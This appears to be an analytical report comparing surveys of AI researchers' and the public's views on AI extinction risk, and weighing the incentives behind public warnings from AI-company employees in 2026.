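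The two surveys also sampled different populations. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, while the London team's archive includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the London respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

The London team asked people to type an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 did. After trying software and finding the results unhelpful, the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, putting each answer in up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 people. Alignment and control, meaning getting AI to do what humans want and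 keeping it under their control, was a separate category and got 4.0%.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", and points to the larger group who worried about controlling future AI systems. Three smaller categories also seem related: advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, these add up to 12%, which would make them the most common worry on the list. The true total is probably lower, because the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%, so many answers must have been counted in more than one category.

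Anyone who combines those categories should do the same for the others. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about how people use AI were at least twice as common as worries about losing control of it. Some of the worries about use may have been about extreme outcomes, since Karanam found that few respondents explained what sort of misuse they meant. If a researcher feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, that answer could easily have been counted as malicious use. In AI Impacts' survey, the same fear would have raised the researcher's estimate of the chance that AI advances cause extinction.

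### How the same person can give both answers

The London survey used an open question that allowed one answer, so it measured only what researchers found most worrying about AI. Its figure for extinction would have been 0% even if every researcher had ranked extinction second. AI Impacts used a closed question that named extinction and required a number, so it also collected estimates from people who seldom think about the subject.

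A researcher could give extinction a 5% probability and be almost certain that AI will flood the internet with false information. If asked for her greatest worry, she may well name misinformation, because it is already happening and she sees it every day. She would count towards the 8.8% in London, and her extinction estimate would match the median of 5% in AI Impacts' survey, without any contradiction between her answers.

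AI Impacts' 2024 results suggest that many researchers do think this way. Given a list of possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals, according to Portfolio. Yet in the same survey, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. The 46% is also far higher than the few per cent who named existential risk or alignment in London, presumably because respondents could express concern about as many items as they liked.

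A sceptic can still doubt that anyone who names hype as their greatest worry believes there is a 5% chance that everyone will die. Hype got 5.1% in the London survey, more than existential risk. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see how exaggerated marketing could be worse. On this view, the London results support the suspicion that many people write 5% without having a real estimate.

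People's worries are a poor guide to what they think is most dangerous. A driver may know that a fatal crash is the worst thing that could happen on the way to work and still spend the trip worrying about being late. So the London survey can't show that researchers' probabilities are insincere, only that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. Someone who had read only the headlines about the 5% might not have guessed that.

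O'Donovan and colleagues also say the answers indicate that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. That is hard to infer from a question about one worry, and another of their results suggests otherwise. Among their respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at most tasks) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The question gave no definition and no date, so some of those who agreed may have been thinking of a distant future.

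Belief in AGI seems to affect what researchers worry about. Among those who considered it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. Those who expected AGI were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI seems to make some researchers keen and others afraid. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of all respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should.

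Another difference is that AI Impacts told respondents, in one of its questions, to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, while the London team's open question included no such instruction. Without it, a researcher who thinks current methods will never lead to AGI has little reason to name extinction as a worry. Many researchers had such doubts at the time. In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of those surveyed were academics, according to The Decoder.

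The two teams also disagree about what researchers can usefully be asked. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and note that it is an organisation with a focus on existential risk. UK Research and Innovation, a public body, funded their own work, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). But they have a view as well, since they want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Each team chose a form of question that suited its view. Outsiders will learn more from AI Impacts about how likely researchers think extinction is, and more from the London survey about what occupies them.

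### What counts as a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the study in which 18 of 24 risks passed 10%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method. In the first round, each expert rated the risks independently and could add reasons. In the second, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and read the reasons, all without names, and could change their answers. The third round repeated this with the new results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

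The method has advantages over a single questionnaire. The comments are anonymous, so people are less likely to defer to status, and someone who has misread a definition can notice and correct the mistake. But once experts have read each other's reasons, their answers are no longer independent, so agreement in the third round can't count as 272 separate opinions. The quality of those reasons determines whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of independence.

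The panel also differed from the samples in the other two surveys. Panellists needed two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions risk managers from large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and government policymakers. Some joined by invitation, some through colleagues, and some by volunteering through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts, particularly since they rated only the risks they specialised in.

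For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming they would add practical, cost-effective ones. Without new safeguards, the experts gave dangerous capabilities in AI systems the highest chance of catastrophe, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. They gave even false information a 12.8% chance.

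These percentages include harms far smaller than human extinction, which helps explain why they look far more alarming than AI Impacts' medians even though they cover only five years. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (about $12 for each person alive), or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. An expert who gave a loss of that size a 12% chance, and human extinction a one in ten thousand chance, would have reported about a 12% chance of catastrophe.

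Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. Ordinary harms may still reach the higher threshold. If a type of fraud cost $20 billion a year, an expert who added up five years of losses would get $100 billion, even if the fraud never got worse. The experts may also have had different harms in mind for the same risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may have focused on the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial losses.

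Estimates are much lower when the threshold is stricter. In forecasting tournaments that set it at 800 million deaths, the probabilities for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The participants were different too, so the gap can't all be attributed to the threshold, but this threshold is 800 times as high and can't be met by financial losses instead of deaths.

The study's percentages are also means, so a few very high estimates may have raised them, as in the example of the nine researchers. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, where this effect would be strongest.

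It is tempting to combine the 18 risks. If each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But the risks overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, that could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons and cyberattacks. If all the catastrophes happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the 21.5% for the most probable risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for a combined figure, and they warn readers not to infer one.

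An outsider can reasonably conclude that specialists in AI risk see large-scale harm this decade as a serious possibility. That is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's, and the study gives little reason to raise or lower an estimate of the chance of extinction. The result closest to loss of control is the estimate for harm from AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, which was about 17% without new safeguards and 9% with them. Even that estimate includes purely financial disasters.

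The panel provides further evidence that experts' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they judge it to be. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24, although it ranked twentieth by severity. This may be partly because every expert could choose from the whole list, including risks outside their speciality.

### Groups that choose themselves

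The highest estimates from people who work in the field come from a much smaller group. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. They disagreed a great deal, with the middle half of the answers running from 14% to 50%, but even the lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median researcher's in 2023.

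This survey measures how worried the leaders of one community are, not how worried AI experts are in general. People seldom become leaders of an organisation that works on existential risk unless they already think the risk is substantial, and those who dismiss it don't get invited. The survey's question, like AI Impacts', also combines extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely.

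People without expertise can also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. They picked a range instead of writing a number, and they answered more than two years after AI Impacts' 2023 respondents, during which AI improved a great deal. Still, the simplest explanation for a median about ten times as high is that worried people are more likely to attend an event about AI existential risk.

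*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that selection may also give surveys of AI researchers too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since people who think AI is a dead end are less likely to make a career of it. This optimism might raise estimates of extinction risk rather than lower them, because in the London survey people who believed in AGI were more likely to worry about existential risk.

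The most recent poll of researchers to attract attention is from October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation. According to a Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Asked about the most advanced systems, 39.2% wanted development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The total of 54.9% fits the majority in the survey Sandle described, so the two reports are probably about the same poll.

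A random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share could be between 45% and 65%. The poll therefore can't establish that a majority of researchers want to slow down. An online poll by a news publication is also unlikely to be random. The respondents worked on subjects as different as alignment and autonomous systems, and nearly 44% of them were from Europe.

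The poll is more useful as evidence of how answer formats affect results. Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend. In the London survey, alignment and control got 4.0%. Researchers may have become more worried since 2024, but with only a few broad options, each was bound to get a larger share than it would have among 51 categories. Misuse ranked above loss of control in both surveys, and that ranking is more reliable than either survey's percentages.

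Researchers' opinions about AGI may have shifted more. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed and only 3.9% said it was impossible. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad.

None of these surveys has reached many people at the leading companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from those companies and from universities. The researchers were divided over whether AI that builds better AI would cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of systems creates the next one faster. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common an opinion is, but they can record people's reasons for holding it, which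 Dietterich thought were missing from AI Impacts' questionnaire.

### Researchers compared with the public

Researchers are much more positive about AI than the public. In the London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are balanced, and only 9% said the risks are greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. On a related question, 36% of the British public said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

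The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those working in Britain didn't differ much from the rest on any major issue. The 87% also includes people who think the risks are as great as the benefits, so it would be wrong to report that 87% of researchers think AI will do more good than harm.

An American survey found a similar gap. The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and a sample of US adults how AI would affect the country over the next twenty years. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected a positive effect, compared with only 17% of the public. Despite their optimism, the experts wanted more regulation, as did the public.

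Researchers and the public agree much more closely about harms. When the London team asked which negative effects AI could have, researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three the British public had chosen. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was reduced social contact. A member of the public who consults experts about these harms will mostly find that they share her worries.

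Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) looked at risks and benefits together. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. Only 9.5% of scientists were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public.

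Researchers' optimism doesn't show that they think AI is safe. The scientists in Bao's survey were about twice as likely as the public to think that AI is both very risky and very beneficial. This helps explain the 87%. A researcher who gives disaster a 10% chance may think the risk is worth taking for the cures and greater wealth in the other 90%, but members of the public might not agree.

In the London survey, researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to worry about hype (7% compared with 4%), but Karanam found that about 3% of them named existential risk, the same as in universities. Working for a company seems to go with a lower opinion of the public's fears, but not with less concern about existential risk.

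The public is now worried about extinction. In September 2026 the polling company Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States, about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Between 55% and 65% in each country called it moderate, substantial or almost certain, and an average of 12% chose "almost certain", according to a Ukrainian report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. But "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 30% to another. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose estimate was 10%, might also have chosen "moderate", so we can't tell from these answers whether the public or researchers are more worried.

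The poll took place within days of prominent warnings from people in the industry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which may describe the American part of the same poll, links the poll to those warnings and reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. If the warnings caused much of this worry, the public's opinion adds little evidence beyond the warnings.

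### The surveys side by side

Where only the year of publication is given, the date says so.

| Who answered | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors at leading AI venues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 4,260 authors of AI papers (University College London) | June–July 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries you most, in your own words | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 11% malicious use |
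| The same 4,260 authors | June–July 2024 | Balance of AI's benefits and risks | 87% say benefits outweigh or balance risks; British public in 2023, 57% |
| 1,580 authors at leading AI venues (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 1,013 AI experts (Pew) | Published 2025 | AI's effect on the United States over twenty years | 56% expect it to be positive; US public, 17% |
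| 2,352 AI scientists (Bao and colleagues) | Published 2025 | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits | 40.9% see high risks and high benefits; public, 21.2% |
| 272 specialists in AI risk (MIT Delphi study) | September–November 2025 | Probability that each of 24 risks causes, for example, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss within five years | At least 10% for 18 risks, without new safeguards |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
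| 103 authors of AI papers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | Biggest risk from AI in the next ten years, from a short list | 37.9% human misuse, 20.4% AI with unintended goals |

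## What researchers gain or lose by warning

Most people who filled in these surveys had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, which the public saw only as totals. The people whose warnings spread in September 2026 gave their names, and nearly all of them worked or had worked for an AI company. Listeners had to consider what these people stood to gain or lose by speaking, as well as what they knew.

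### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, after a longer time at OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

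His complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was therefore making a prediction about companies he knew well rather than exposing a secret.

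Within a day, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave a personal estimate, not Anthropic's, of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He later said that the risk from today's models is low, according to Financial Express, so the 10% refers to systems that nobody has built yet. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also backed Coxon and wrote that the most senior employees are the most concerned.

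On September 9, OpenAI announced that Christiano had joined the board of its nonprofit foundation. In a statement quoted by Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano has studied the dangers of AI for years, so his concern was less informative than the word "now", which he explained by the recent growth in AI's capabilities and the continuing difficulty of alignment. By November he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He was forecasting what AI would be capable of, without predicting that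 it would overthrow the government.

Later in September the nonprofit Palisade Research published video testimonies from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the employees said their concern was sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Palisade works on AI safety, so it had little reason to film employees who weren't concerned.

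The opinions of these five or six speakers are unlikely to be independent, because they have shared so many workplaces. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, wrote an influential safety paper with Amodei in 2016, as Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Irving, who took part in Palisade's project, has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind.

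### What signers agreed to in 2023

Coxon was repeating what others had already said, as *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) observed. The best-known earlier warning came on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, as *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

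Signers did not have to give a probability, a date or a way extinction might happen. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sign in good conscience, because even that amounts to eight million expected deaths, and so could someone who put it at 50%. Signers did not promise to stop or slow anything, and they did not endorse any law. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading AI companies, could all sign without changing what their companies did the next day. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, though the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes Meta's absence.

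People who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* can't consistently dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, or as too remote for governments to spend time on. If they do, anyone can look up their names. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But some of the signatures are better evidence about how widely the worry had spread than about AI. The statement lists signers as "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes a congressman, a constitutional lawyer and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

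The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously. Researchers who feared looking foolish risked much less by signing alongside Hinton and Bengio than by speaking out alone. This probably led some to voice worries they had kept to themselves, but it also made each new signature less risky than the one before and gave the public less new evidence.

### How a warning could pay

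On the day the statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that such warnings can be sincere and still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to convince investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. A technology that could end civilisation sounds very powerful, and customers may conclude that it can also handle routine tasks such as office email.

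Serazio also recalls the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for an immediate moratorium on building more powerful systems. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. The letter didn't scare investors away, though they may have ignored it and invested because of the products.

Warnings might also attract staff. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher, told Gulf News in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* that AI companies find doomsday arguments tempting because the arguments help them recruit "certain types of folks". He thinks the arguments are science fiction. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he probably knows something about how the company discusses risk and has no reason to insult it.

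Critics disagree about what AI companies want from governments. The Los Angeles Times describes cynics who think the biggest companies are inviting regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suspects almost the opposite. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, he says that companies asking for a slowdown are really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", meaning the laws that make them liable for harm their products cause. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* says that talk of an all-powerful machine sets nations competing to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation.

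Asking for rules, asking for relief from rules and asking for nothing could each be self-interested for some company at some time. But if all three count as signs of self-interest, the accusation would fit whatever the companies did. An outsider can test it better by checking whether a company supports the parts of a particular bill that would cost it money.

Researchers who warn about AI may have motives besides money. Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and that these men now seem to believe it. On this view, they think AI is so dangerous because their own genius produced it. Ball also objects that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Marx, a critic of the technology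 industry, similarly warns against treating the industry as the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading.

These objections are mostly about expertise, though, and would hold even if every researcher worked for free. The argument from advertising is about profit, but profit alone doesn't make a warning false. A vaccine maker profits when people fear measles, and measles is still dangerous. The argument depends on whether the speaker would have given the same warning if the danger were small, and Serazio's "intentional or not" leaves that open.

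A company could also mislead the public without anyone lying. Suppose it hires people whose fears make its work seem important and lets them post freely, while its lawyers discourage remarks about dull and expensive failures. The public would then get a distorted picture of what employees think.

### What warnings have cost

Kantrowitz replies in Big Technology that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure". AI is already unpopular in the United States. Politicians used the September warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) makes the same point about the warnings' effect on customers, comparing AI to a microwave whose makers admit it will paralyse your family and might kill you.

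The companies' plans to sell shares offered a rough test. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, says Altman called an OpenAI listing in 2026 inadvisable, mainly because of growing concerns about safety. That looks like a large cost, but Nolan had already reported on September 9 that OpenAI's timetable was slipping towards the next year. Anthropic went ahead in November with the biggest share offering ever. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion in the offering and $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). In September, people had talked of a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

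The warnings didn't stop investors from buying. Too much else happened between September and November to tell whether they lowered the price. The advertising theory would predict that they raised it, but nobody has good evidence that they did.

Reuters reported that Anthropic also planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to disclose risks before they go public, and lawyers have good reason to include remote ones, so Anthropic might well have written the same sentence even if its staff had put the risk at 0.1%.

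In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter is some evidence against the idea that companies welcome frightening warnings as free advertising, because they would then have had little reason to restrict them. But technology companies also use such agreements to protect trade secrets, and Platformer complained that the signers offered few details.

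### Statements against interest

People rarely say things that could make them lose a job or a fortune unless they believe them. American courts rely on this in one exception to their usual ban on hearsay. A judge may admit a statement by someone who can't testify if it was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose that a warning comes from people who profit from it, and the outsider with the 2.08% estimate thinks the chance that they would give it is 80% if the risk is 10%, as in the original example, but 60% instead of 20% if the risk is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 80/60, or about 1.3, and her estimate rises only to about 2.6%. Now suppose that the speaker will be fired for warning. Hardly anyone would then speak up, so the outsider might put the chance of a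 warning at 10% if the risk is 10% and 2% if it is 0.1%. The ratio is 5, and the outsider's estimate rises to 5.6%.

| The speaker | Chance of a warning if the risk is 10% | Chance of a warning if the risk is 0.1% | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| The original example | 80% | 20% | 5.05% | 0.7% |
| Loses by warning | 10% | 2% | 5.6% | 1.9% |

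The silence of people who would lose by warning is hardly reassuring, because they would probably have kept quiet whether or not they were worried. This matters for employees of AI companies, most of whom have said nothing in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Reuters that since the attack on Hugging Face, many former colleagues had contacted him privately with their concerns.

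Ordinary listeners reason in much the same way, but without the arithmetic. An essayist in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* couldn't easily find in one speaker the biases suspected in others, and concluded that the chance of disaster or extinction must be higher than before.

A sacrifice is good evidence that people mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right. In Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, Nathan Lambert says that Coxon acted genuinely and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he thinks complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. He also supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and worries that governments will restrict them if a serious incident occurs. It would suit him to call Coxon a fraud, so his concession counts for more than the same words would from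 Palisade.

But Lambert also thinks many of those employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. He says people at the companies work with "a religious energy", and that living among them would distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. Giving up shares doesn't rule out this distortion, because people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Whose interest lies where

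Executives have the most mixed motives. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all spoke in favour of it. If every company slowed down together, each would lose much less than it would by slowing down alone, and the leaders would keep their position. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon later told an audience at Stanford that the companies only give "lip service" to slowing down, to keep large numbers of employees from leaving. Irving said that when the companies talk about slowing down, they mean "don't speed up a lot". An executive's warning therefore belongs in the first row of the table. A company gives the public stronger evidence when it holds back a finished model, as OpenAI did in September, because it gives up sales, although fear of lawsuits could also lead it to do so.

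Employees who own shares lose money if their warnings lead a government to halt their company's work, and gain if Serazio is right that warnings work as advertising. People in Palisade's videos said that the companies celebrate those who build new models more than those who urge caution, so a warning from inside OpenAI or DeepMind probably hurts an employee's standing with colleagues. At Anthropic, where Coxon and Marks both describe concern as common, Hubinger's 10% estimate can't have shocked many colleagues. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence was more awkward, because finding one is part of his job. But it was also partly in his interest, since an unsolved problem is a reason to give his team more money.

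Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Other researchers who resigned over safety had stayed for years and presumably received their shares before leaving. But Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, and in November the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether this undermined his credibility. Coxon called the shares "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later, after people mocked him online, he promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations.

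Coxon's shares damage his credibility less than Reich implies. If warnings hurt AI companies, as Kantrowitz thinks, Coxon was warning against his own interest while he held the shares. He stood to profit from them only if warnings raise the companies' value. He may gain in other ways. Kantrowitz says that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers from lobby groups, though he doesn't think this invalidates the warnings. Coxon now plans to work for a nonprofit. Lambert notes that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, which is normal practice, and that nobody expected the post to spread so far.

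However sincere Coxon was, the news that *somebody* had resigned in alarm was weak evidence. Suppose that a company has 3,000 employees and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year, even if the risk is only 0.1%. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

Even if a resignation were certain when the risk is 10%, the likelihood ratio would be at most 100/95, or about 1.05. The press would have reported whoever left. Such selective reporting less easily explains why more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July, though signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning. Someone could also support the letter's request for tools to slow down automated AI development without expecting extinction.

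Academics usually have little money at stake. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and since then has had no employer to please or embarrass. Warnings bring academics attention, and Ball would presumably add that they are flattered to have invented something that could end the world. But few scientists enjoy telling people that their life's work may prove disastrous. Neither the attention nor the flattery seems strong enough to explain a warning by itself, so academics come closest to the original example.

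Some advocates are paid to warn about AI risk. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kokotajlo now runs a research group called the AI Futures Project. Most people in such jobs probably took them because they were already worried, so there is no need to suspect them of pretending. But because warning is their job, the public learns almost nothing from their continued warnings, though it would learn a good deal if one of them announced that the risk had fallen. Their arguments should be judged by the same standards as anyone else's.

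Some people benefit from reassuring the public. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS News that there is a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Demand for Nvidia's chips, which power large language models, had made it the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion. When the interviewer asked why Americans should trust him, he said that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of AI. That gives him a reason to prevent accidents, but an even stronger reason to tell customers not to worry. Suppose the outsider thinks Huang had a 95% chance of sounding this calm if the risk is 10%, and a 99% chance if it is 0.1%. Hearing him then lowers her estimate of the risk from 2.08% to about 2.0%.

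Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang has also said AI leaders must have "ulterior reasons" for their warnings. Anyone who discounts Amodei on those grounds has to discount Huang too.

### Who joins and who leaves

People's opinions about AI affect which jobs they take, so the people in one profession can seem mostly worried and those in another mostly calm, even if everyone is honest. Imagine 1,000 computer science graduates, of whom 300 are worried about extinction and 700 are not. Of the worried graduates, 20% become safety researchers and 10% go on to build AI. Of the others, 1% become safety researchers and 30% go on to build AI. The result is 67 safety researchers, 60 of them worried, and 240 builders, 30 of them worried.

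Of the graduates, 30% were worried, compared with 90% of the safety researchers and 12.5% of the builders. None of them has learned anything about AI since graduating, so the difference between the two professions is entirely a selection effect. An outsider who asked only safety researchers would overestimate how worried informed people are, and one who asked only builders would underestimate it.

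The invented percentages make the effect look tidier than it is. Selection of this kind probably explains much of the high estimates in the survey of safety leaders. Its effect on builders is harder to judge, because some people build AI because of their fears about it. According to the Los Angeles Times, a group left OpenAI to create Anthropic partly because of disagreement about the dangers, and a company with that history will tend to attract worried engineers. If Guerrero-Saade is right about recruitment, other companies attract them too. Builders at Anthropic could therefore be more worried than computer scientists in general, while builders at a company that never talks about extinction could be less worried.

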